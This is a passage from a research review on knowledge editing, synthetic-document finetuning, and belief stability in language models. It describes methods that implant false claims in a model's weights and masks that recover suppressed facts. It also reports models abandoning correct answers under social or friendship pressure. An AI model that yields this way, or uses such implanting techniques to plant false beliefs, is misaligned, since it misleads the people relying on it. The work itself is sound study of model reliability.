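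*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the division does not hold when the prompt changes. The paper compared single false sentences with coherent paragraphs that supported the same false answer. In Gemma-2B, it ranked heads by how much switching each one off changed the probability of the prompt's answer. Two of the top four heads for single sentences had the opposite effect for paragraphs. Switching off one of these two heads raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with a sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with a paragraph.

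A single head can therefore contribute to both answers. Its contribution depends on the activations it receives from earlier layers, which depend on the prompt. This also makes it hard to combine changes to several components. With paragraphs, the memorized answer had a probability of only 0.03. Switching off the most useful component raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Changes in earlier layers had apparently altered what the later components did.

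Li and colleagues dealt with this by running the model twice. On the first run, they recorded the outputs of a few heads whose effects were consistent across different kinds of conflict. On the second, they added scaled copies of those outputs to the same heads. In most tests, this steered models towards the prompt or towards memory better than switching heads off. The method still requires someone to choose in advance which source the model should follow. A model reading a mixture of definitions, facts and mistakes would have to make that choice for each sentence.

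### How does a model carry out an "if X then A, else B" rule?

A prompt can state both a convention and when it applies, for example "use Q + W if the question is about chemistry, otherwise use Q − W". To follow such a prompt, a model has to test the condition and then produce the matching answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) asked in *Test, then Route* whether these are separate steps inside a model. Their main rule was to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Each prompt also contained eight worked examples.

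They used activation patching on a prompt with the number 8, for which the right answer is "dog". They replaced the activation at the last word, one layer at a time, with the one from other prompts in which they had changed the number, the rule or both. The swapped rule gives "cat" for numbers greater than 5 and "dog" for the rest.

| Source of the copied activation | Its condition | Its answer | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if the layer carries the answer |
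|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The two prompts with the swapped rule distinguish the possibilities. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, activations copied at layers 20 to 22 changed the output according to the condition (whether the number was greater than 5), and those copied from layer 23 onwards changed it according to the answer word. The model had computed the condition before it selected a word. Across three models and six languages, 17 of the 18 combinations passed a strict test for a separate condition step, and the other narrowly missed it.

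The step from condition to answer was less general. The researchers found directions in the activations that switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but these had almost no effect when the answers were "fox" and "owl". They did not find a single reusable component that could connect any condition to any answer.

A model might therefore represent "this is a chemistry question" in a way that can affect many later choices, yet need separate connections to produce a plus sign in one formula and a different unit in another. That would help explain why a model can identify which convention applies and still not use it, as in Miao and colleagues' tests of units. But the dog-and-cat rule differs greatly from the conventions of thermodynamics, because it has no competing meaning in the model's training text, the prompt illustrates it eight times, and the answer is a single word.

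### Applying a rule once and keeping to it

Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can apply a stated rule once. A redefinition item requires one answer, and the dog-and-cat rule applies to one word. The interface tests use longer programs, but each test changes only one function. A physics derivation may require the same convention many times. For example, if an engine takes a gas through four stages and back to its starting point, the model may have to choose the sign of W at every stage before it adds up the work.

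Small error rates could matter over a long derivation. Suppose a derivation uses a definition 50 times, with an independent chance of error each time. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.8% on the redefinition items, and a model with that accuracy on each use would complete about 90% of derivations without an error. At GPT-5.6 Terra's 95%, it would complete only about 8% without an error. Real uses are not independent, though, because each line a model writes influences the next.

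The closest evidence comes from the 2023 arithmetic tests, in which Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-, three- and four-digit numbers. Longer numbers require the same carrying rule in more columns. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much faster in other bases than in base 10. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to memorized base-10 sums, so it may reflect a lack of practice in other bases more than a return to base 10. The programs that combined an old function with its replacement are a clearer example of inconsistency within one answer, but they came from a small model.

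Researchers could test this directly by stating a sign convention once, setting a problem with many stages, and checking the sign at every stage. They could also run the same problem in the model's default convention, to distinguish a return to the default from ordinary mistakes in long calculations. Restating the convention halfway through would show whether repetition helps.

A harder test would change the convention partway through the prompt, as textbooks sometimes do when they move to a new topic. The model would then have to follow the later definition. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to favor the first text when they summarize conflicting ones. When the texts were about different things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of the texts' combined influence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries. It is not clear whether models would also favor an earlier definition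 over a later one.

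## What happens to the old answer when a model is edited?

A definition in a prompt affects a model's answers only while the prompt is in its context. To change an answer permanently, a developer has to change the model's weights. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to change a single stored fact, which they call knowledge editing. One way is a targeted edit, a calculated change to a few weight matrices. Another is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on generated documents that assume the new claim is true.

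Both methods can make a model state the new answer, but the model may still contain the old one. The model should keep the old answer if it belongs to a legitimate convention, but not if it was a mistake.

### How does a targeted edit work?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, then restored one internal activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those. The MLPs contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

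Meng and colleagues concluded that an MLP in the middle layers works like a lookup table. A weight matrix W multiplies one activation, the key, which identifies the subject. The result is another activation, the value, which carries facts about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W so that the key for the Space Needle, k\*, produces a new value, v\*, that leads the model to answer "Paris":

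Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the change away from patterns that many keys share. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals the intended value, v\*.

The formula also shows how an edit affects other subjects. Suppose keys have only two entries, k\* is (1, 0), and C is the identity matrix, which has no effect. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value exactly, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. Real keys have thousands of entries, so many more subjects can have keys that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

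The method finds v\* by searching for a vector that makes "Paris" probable without changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". It finds k\* by placing 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the resulting keys, so that the edit works wherever the name appears. This averaging suits a fact that has simply changed, but it is a drawback for a convention because it removes most of the information about the context that the key might have carried.

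Later methods build on ROME. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. AlphaEdit limits the change to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged.

### Is the original fact still there?

Researchers usually test an edit by asking the question again in the same or similar words, and targeted edits do very well on this test. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit "superficial" if the model passes the test but returns to its original answer when certain other text comes before the question. The seven methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 95% to 100% of questions without added text. With added text, the original answer returned in 29% to 73% of cases, depending on the method and the text. It returned most often with AlphaEdit, which had a perfect score on the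 questions without added text.

These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the team built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem. The team also found that some attention heads in later layers carry information about the original answer to the final word. But heads can pass on information from the prompt too, so this is only moderate evidence that the weights still store the original fact.

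*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on adding text to the prompt. They trained a mask on one set of edits and applied it to edits of other facts. The mask is a fixed pattern that switches off a small share of the weights in an edited matrix. The table gives the share of these other facts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one. The figures without the mask show how completely the edits had worked.

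| Method | Model | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 0.2% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 0.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.7% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 7.2% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 0.2% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.0% | 70% |

The mask switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the matrix, and the original answer usually became the model's top prediction again. The mask's training did not include these facts, so the original answers must have come from the model's remaining weights.

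Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress knowledge rather than overwrite it. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as usual. Attention in later layers carried this signal forward, while the later MLPs worked much as before. In Llama-3.2, the signal was weaker at the edited layer and grew in later ones.

The design of ROME makes this result less surprising. It changes one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, so any other layers that help to recall Seattle stay the same. The edit does overwrite that layer's output for that key. The study covers two methods and models with up to 7 billion weights, and it leaves AlphaEdit for future work. The mask also failed to restore roughly a fifth to a third of the original facts, which may have been lost or just harder to recover.

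### Training on documents instead

Synthetic document finetuning changes many more weights and gives the model much more to learn from. For each claim, *Believe It or Not* began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then proposed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, suggested ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them. *Believe It or Not* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, kept the model from bringing up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

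The study uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when the prompt tells it to question what it has learned, or when a second model argues against the claim.
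- Internal representation: the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

The researchers used 24 false claims to compare document finetuning with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt chosen as the most convincing of 20. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, even though the researchers had broken each claim into many single-sentence edits. The system prompt did well on generality, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Document finetuning did well on generality and held up under challenge, except with the least plausible claims.

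A standard truth probe of the model's internal representations gave similar results for document finetuning and the system prompt, mostly classifying the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The prompted claims still collapsed in a debate, which is a reason not to rely on a probe alone.

The researchers then trained a stricter classifier on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. The table shows its results for document finetuning beside the robustness results.

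| Kind of claim | Example | Withstands challenge? | Can the stricter classifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Mostly | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
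| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the claim as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifier may have detected that instead.

The model trained on the false law of gravity used an inverse cube in physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. This is probably because the false law contradicts so much other knowledge. While little else depends on which golf tour Johnson joined, the inverse square law is connected to the orbits of the planets, the length of the year and many worked problems. The new documents can replace only some of this knowledge, and when a question draws on the rest, the model has a basis for rejecting the false law. In Krestnikov's experiments,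 too, a false rule of algebra did worse once solutions had to agree with another area of mathematics.

After six claims were implanted in Qwen3-32B, having it reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly changed its answers. Its reasoning sometimes included the usual advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still the implanted 450°F.

Training on synthetic documents has uses beyond implanting falsehoods. As one of three steps in aligning its Claude models, Anthropic trains them on synthetic documents that reflect the principles it has set for them.

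### Accepting both answers

A model that gives the new answer may still agree with the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this with 150 invented facts, for example that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten different wordings of each fact. Once a model had learned the facts, they replaced the answer in every sentence with a new one and continued training.

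When the researchers asked the updated models for the cure, the models named the new drug and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each drug was the cure, the models said yes to both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training text, which contained no statement that the old answer had stopped being right. Real updates often omit this too. For example, a journalist may report that a company has appointed a new head without saying that the previous one has left.

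Accepting both answers is sometimes correct. A disease can have two cures, so a model that reads about a second one has no reason to reject the first. But accepting both is wrong when a question has only one right answer, such as who runs a company now. It would be useful to know whether models distinguish these cases.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. Both models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than one that had held the rank a week earlier or later, and the difference faded as the gap between the weeks grew to five.

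This is weaker evidence that old answers survive updates. A song that was third last week is probably close to third this week, so the claim is harder to reject simply because it is nearly right. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, which looks more like imprecise memory for dates than an old answer persisting after an update. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

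### Do edits survive later training?

Developers often finetune a model for a new task after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested how this affects the edits in 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. Most of the finetuning used commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts. The table shows how many of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits worked before and after finetuning. LoRA is a form of finetuning that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights.

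| Model | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After finetuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Finetuning generally made edits less reliable. But finetuning all the weights left the edits in GPT-J almost unchanged, and it raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL from 78% to 81%.

When an edit fails in this table, the model may be giving a third answer rather than the original. The study also used another test, CounterFact, which compares the new answer directly with the original. On that test, LoRA reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 from 99% to 52%, so the original answer overtook the new one in nearly half the cases.

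Cheng and colleagues were also surprised to find that finetuning only the unedited layers damaged the edits more than finetuning every layer did. This is consistent with Holmov and colleagues' explanation of how edits work. If an edit depends on later layers to carry its signal forward, changing those layers can disable it.

Facts that a model learns by finetuning, like those inserted by targeted edits, are fragile. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the invented answers they had learned, though they could still recognize many of them.

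### Suppressed but not supplanted?

Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded from students' slower answers that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions without replacing them. The evidence of suppression is more direct for targeted edits. Nobody can switch off part of a student's knowledge of astronomy to check whether the earlier intuition is intact, but applying the mask to an edited model did something close to this.

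The mechanism that suppresses the old answer is quite different in a student and an edited model, though. A student who learns that air is matter also learns why, and can use the idea to explain why a balloon gets heavier as it fills. A targeted edit mostly changes one association, much like a student memorizing a correction for a test. Holmov and colleagues note that such edits fail to carry over to related facts, and suggest that this is because the original knowledge is still in place.

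Document finetuning is closer to teaching, and it is harder to tell whether the old answer survives. With the false law of gravity, the model clearly kept its old knowledge, since it could still use it to find the mistake. With plausible claims, the model defended the new answer, and its activations looked like those for true statements. The old answer may have been gone, or the tests may all have failed to detect it. The masking study did not examine finetuned models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model with an implanted belief may only be playing a role, or may hold the belief in some contexts but not others.

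So the phrase describes ROME and MEMIT edits well, and it also describes document finetuning well when the new claim contradicts basic knowledge. It is not yet known whether it fits plausible claims learned from documents.

### What if both answers are right?

All of these studies treat a surviving old answer as a failure or a curiosity. But suppose a developer wants a model trained mostly on physics textbooks to also help chemistry students. If the developer replaced ΔU = Q − W with ΔU = Q + W, physics students would get the wrong sign. The model needs to keep both equations and learn which cues go with each.

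Standard editing methods take a subject, a relation and an old answer, and replace the old answer with a new one. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) argues that, for facts that change over time, edits to the weights can't represent several states of one fact, and later edits overwrite earlier ones.

The newest designs still aim to replace one answer with another. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits models that have a separate memory, in which short sequences of words look up stored vectors. It changes only these vectors. On CounterFact, 99.5% of edits succeeded on the original wording and 97.0% on new wordings, with little effect on unrelated facts. But the memory looks up only the last few words, so "chemistry" in the first line of a problem could not select a different entry for "work" ten lines later. Other parts of the model would have to use that cue.

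*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to editing a model so that both answers remain. In its example, a model updated on the US presidency should name Donald Trump for 2025 and when the question has no date, but still name Joe Biden for 2023.

They first explain why two separate edits would interfere. A targeted edit adds some matrix ΔW to the weights. If k₁ and k₂ are the keys for the same subject under the two dates, the difference between the changes they receive is limited by

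‖ΔWk₁ − ΔWk₂‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k₁ − k₂‖.

If the date hardly affects the key, the right-hand side is small, and the edit changes both answers in nearly the same way. In Llama 3, the activations at the end of the subject's name had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 under different dates. Huang and colleagues treat the difference as practically zero and call this a geometric limit, which is a little too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 still differ by about 24% of that length, so a large enough ΔW could separate them, though it would probably disturb other facts.

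Their solution is to write one value that later layers can read in two ways. PRISM Edit searches for a vector that minimizes

L(new answer, later date) + 2L(old answer, earlier date) + 2L(new answer, no date) + a penalty for side effects,

where each L is −log of the probability of the intended answer. The model's existing ability to use dates does the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 real changes, such as new employers and new head coaches. The other editing methods received the old and new facts as separate edits.

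| Llama 3 (8B) | New answer, later date | Old answer, earlier date | Both right | New answer, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% | 14.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% |

PRISM Edit did best, but it got both answers right for little more than a third of the facts. On an easier set of invented changes, it got both right for 82%, compared with 47% for AlphaEdit. The unedited model knew few of the older answers in the table, so PRISM Edit was mostly teaching it both answers rather than preserving ones it already knew.

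The researchers also blocked attention to find out in which layers the edited model relied on the date. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts with both answers right from 74% to 23%, while blocking it in later layers had no such effect. This fits poorly with their account, in which the date takes effect in late layers. It fits better with Niwa and colleagues' finding that the year changes the representation of a name such as Ronaldo in fairly early layers.

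The same approach might also teach a sign convention, with little change to the formula. "Chemistry" and "physics" would replace the two dates, and the plus and minus signs would replace the two answers. Huang and colleagues suggest extending the method to other kinds of context, but they tested only dates, with two answers for each fact. An edit of this kind also attaches to a named subject, such as a country or a footballer, whereas the sign of W has no such subject and affects every line of a calculation.

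Without the third term of the formula, the model gave the new answer to undated questions only 36% to 45% of the time, so whoever edits the model has to choose its default answer separately. The current president is an obvious default, but there isn't an obvious one for the sign of W, and it might be better to train the model to state which convention it is using.

### Training a model to depend on a cue

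Finetuning can also make an answer depend on the prompt, sometimes by accident. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited with long passages often recalled a fact poorly unless the prompt also contained the text that preceded it in training. The fact was in the weights, but the model had learned to produce it only after that text. This dependence is a fault for ordinary facts, but some of it is desirable for conventions, provided that the cue is the subject or the course and not the exact wording of a training document.

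In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately created the dependence. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a marked part of the prompt just before a document that assumed it. They also included ordinary questions where the marked part contained either no fact or an irrelevant one, so that the model would behave as usual when it had no relevant fact. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen in training.

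In 9% of its answers to simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. That rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The effect was weaker when a user challenged the answer, and a model finetuned on the single fact resisted these challenges better. But finetuning on a single fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, a problem the new method largely avoided.

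This is still not quite what handling a convention requires, because the marked part of the prompt contains the fact itself and the model never has to choose between two stored answers. The model is doing something closer to following a stated definition very thoroughly. The training also rewards it for presenting the fact as its own knowledge, which is a drawback when the fact is a convention.

Liu and colleagues trained models to make ten algebra mistakes on request. This is closer to the case of conflicting conventions in one respect, because the models had to choose between procedures they had already learned. But the study used ordinary finetuning rather than editing an existing fact.

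None of these studies tests two legitimate conventions, but a simple experiment could. Researchers could finetune a model on chemistry and physics documents that use opposite signs for W, along with a few that explain why both are right. They could then ask for the sign of W in new problems that mention chemistry, physics or neither. They should also ask the model to verify statements, as Davidson and colleagues did, but name the field each time. The model has learned where each convention applies if it accepts "W is positive when a gas expands" for physics and rejects it for chemistry. If it accepts the statement for both, it has learned only that people write it.

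## Are answers that change with context inconsistent beliefs?

A model that has learned both sign conventions for work (W) should tell a physics student that W is positive for an expanding gas and a chemistry student that it is negative. These seem to be opposite answers to the same question. Whether the model's beliefs are inconsistent depends on what counts as a belief in a model and on whether the two students asked the same question.

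### Do models have beliefs at all?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urges caution with words like "knows" and "believes" because they encourage people to see models as more human than they are. Shanahan argues in part that a bare model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it. Evolution favored people who passed on their genes, yet people also track what is true because that is often useful. Tracking the truth may also be useful for predicting text, as it was for the very small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained.

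Philosophers who take model beliefs seriously disagree about what a belief is. For interpretationists, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a belief is a pattern in a system's overall behavior and doesn't require any particular internal state. Representationalists require an internal state that represents what is believed and helps produce the behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief allow language agents, which are programs built around a model, to have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the term "quasi-belief", which leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs in the full sense.

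Unstable answers are a problem for both views. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording produces very different behavior, no single set of beliefs explains it. One reply they suggest is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, so agents in different conversations can disagree just as two people can. Chalmers similarly ties quasi-beliefs to a conversation and its memory rather than to the model as a whole. Their other suggested reply is that the model's beliefs may be stable while its statements vary, for example because it is trying to please each user. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

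For sign conventions, a simpler answer is that a model could have one stable belief about the gas and express it in two ways.

The philosopher Helton, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. A model that gave the same answer whatever the evidence would fail this requirement, despite being perfectly consistent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's fixed weights don't rule out beliefs, because its activations change during a conversation and it learns from information in the prompt.

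### Two tests of consistency

Write a(q, c) for a model's answer to question q when the prompt sets convention c. Plain consistency asks for the same answer everywhere, so a(q, c) = a(q, d) for any two conventions c and d. Consistency relative to a convention has two parts:

- Answers under one convention fit together. Under the physics convention, for example, the model's values should satisfy ΔU = Q − W.
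- Translating an answer gives the model's answer under the other convention, so T(a(q, c)) = a(q, d), where T translates from c to d. For W, T reverses the sign.

The second test is an illustration, not an established measure, but it fits Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence. They require a belief to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning, but moving "W is positive" from a physics problem to a chemistry problem changes its meaning. They also accept that coherence comes in degrees, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent.

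The table applies the tests to a gas that absorbs 100 J of heat and does 40 J of work.

| W in physics | W in chemistry | Same answer? | Does the translation match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 J | −40 J | no | yes |
| +40 J | +40 J | yes | no |
| −40 J | +40 J | no | yes |

The model in the top row is right under both conventions, although it fails plain consistency. The model in the bottom row is wrong under both. If it also gives 140 J for ΔU each time, it passes the whole second test, and its answers match those of someone who mistakenly thinks the surroundings compressed the gas. A model can be consistent and wrong, which is one reason Herrmann and Levinstein list accuracy as a separate standard. Their other two standards are that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects and that it uses this representation when it writes.

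Accuracy under each convention doesn't determine how consistent a model is. Suppose a model gets the sign of W right in 90% of problems under each convention. It is wrong under at least one convention on at most 20% of the problems, so it is right under both on at least 80%. The figure is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if its errors are independent, and 90% if it fails on the same problems under both conventions.

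Since W has only two possible signs here, two wrong answers also match after translation. The match rate is 80% if the errors never coincide, 82% if they are independent and 100% if they always coincide. At 100%, the model may be misjudging what happened to a tenth of the gases and then translating correctly between conventions. At 80%, it gets every gas right under at least one convention, so its errors are more likely to come from applying the conventions.

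Translation doesn't work for the Bohr atom, because no change of notation turns one unit of angular momentum into none. A consistent language model could still answer one unit when asked what the Bohr model predicts and none when asked what experiments support.

The same approach helps explain why a model's answer has changed during a conversation. If only the convention has changed, naming the old convention should bring back the old answer. If the model's belief has changed, its answer under every convention should differ from the one it would have given before, and the conversation should contain evidence or an argument for the change. If pressure from the user caused the change, the answer may also differ under every convention, but nothing in the conversation justifies it.

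### Can one belief explain many answers?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist view. If a model acts on a belief, a single number for the belief's strength should predict its answers to many prompts. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces the higher result. They used sixteen prompts for each case, asking for probabilities or decisions.

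Some of the prompts described the same decision differently. In one, the model was to act if the probability p of an event was above one third. Another described a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. In the second and third prompts, acting breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, or p = 1/3, so all three have the same threshold.

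Smolin and Wilder modeled each yes-or-no decision as

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)],

where P is the probability that the model acts and z is the strength of its belief. For a given case, z is the same for every prompt. Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were considerably worse for weaker models.

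Wording also affected weaker models more. They often needed a stronger belief before acting when the prompt described a bet, whereas the strongest models mostly treated equivalent prompts alike. This is good evidence that "belief" usefully describes how capable models behave in such decisions, though Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all of this evidence and still deny that models have beliefs.

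The study varied how a prompt described a decision, not the convention, so it doesn't test whether models can move between conventions. But its method could be adapted to do so, because it is already designed to find one belief behind answers that follow different rules. The only change the formula would need is to allow a negative β. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. But a stronger belief that a gas expanded should make "W is positive" more likely with the physics prompt and less likely with the chemistry prompt, which would need the negative β.

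They also examined whether beliefs belong to a model or to a particular conversation. For each case, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Answers that followed one piece still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well than they predicted answers that followed the same piece. This partly supports the idea that each conversation has its own beliefs, but conversations with the same model have much in common. The models received no new evidence and faced no pressure, so the differences came from their own reasoning.

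### Do confident answers survive pressure?

Wu and Xiao found that a model can repeat the same wrong answer ten times. Repeating a right answer also doesn't reliably show that the model will keep giving it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then presented the model with invented answers from other AI agents, who all confidently made the same plausible mistake, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

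The size of that fall depends on the test. In the paper's main experiment, where every simulated agent was again wrong, the same model still answered 62% of one group of questions correctly and 81% of another.

Xu and colleagues had formed those groups with a new measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, which tests whether a model also correctly answers questions about facts related to its answer. For example, one model correctly named Queen Emma as a founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, but answered "no" when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital there. When given an irrelevant question and answer about Queen Victoria first, the model named Victoria as the founder instead.

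If p₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m related questions, the score is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

If p₀ = 1 and the model answers three of four related questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly 20% of the time, the score is 0.2^(1/4), or about 0.67. Each fact in the study had about eight related questions. The table compares the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest, using only facts the model always answered correctly without pressure.

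| Model | Fall in accuracy, low scores | Fall in accuracy, high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that connections to other facts make a belief robust. But the high-scoring facts were also better known and easier, so a model has probably seen them more often. That exposure could explain both the high scores and the robustness, so the connections may not be the cause.

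The study uses facts that have one right answer and don't change over time, so none of the changed answers is a justified change of convention. They may not all be cases of yielding either, since someone who only vaguely remembers who held an office in a mathematical society might reasonably defer to several confident colleagues. For conventions, the score would have to be calculated separately for each convention. Otherwise, a model that knows both sign conventions for W could get a low score just because the related questions didn't specify a field.

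The paper's training method would need even more care, because it trains a model to give the same answer to a question whatever text comes before it. After learning 100 new facts this way, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 60.6% accuracy under pressure, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. But if the preceding text said "this is a chemistry course", the same training would teach the model to ignore a cue it needs. Xu and colleagues also warn that the method could protect false answers from correction.

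Yielding is easier to identify in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026). They challenged 16 models on five well-established claims: that the Earth is round, the Moon landings were real, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. The challenges appealed to friendship or to general doubts about knowledge and never offered evidence against the claims. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers established that they and the model were friends and that friends should trust each other.

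Across the models and claims, Sokol and colleagues found conversations that ended with the model either endorsing the false statement or declining to judge. Some models available in February 2026 took longer to give way than those from October 2025 and resisted challenges that had worked on the earlier models. The researchers chose each challenge in response to the model's previous reply, so the results show that such conversations are possible but don't measure how often ordinary users would have them.

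Friendship isn't evidence about which city is a capital, so these changes can't be justified changes of mind. A model might have treated the conversation as a game in which partners must agree, which would be closer to adopting a convention. Asking "Outside this conversation, which city would an atlas give as Spain's capital?" would help distinguish the two. If the model answered "Madrid", it would have kept the fact and changed only its answers to a friend.

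### How stable is a belief among other beliefs?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask whether a belief holds up alongside everything else a model accepts or has not ruled out. They used truth probes to sort statements into those a model treats as true, as false and as neither. They define the graded stability of a belief P as

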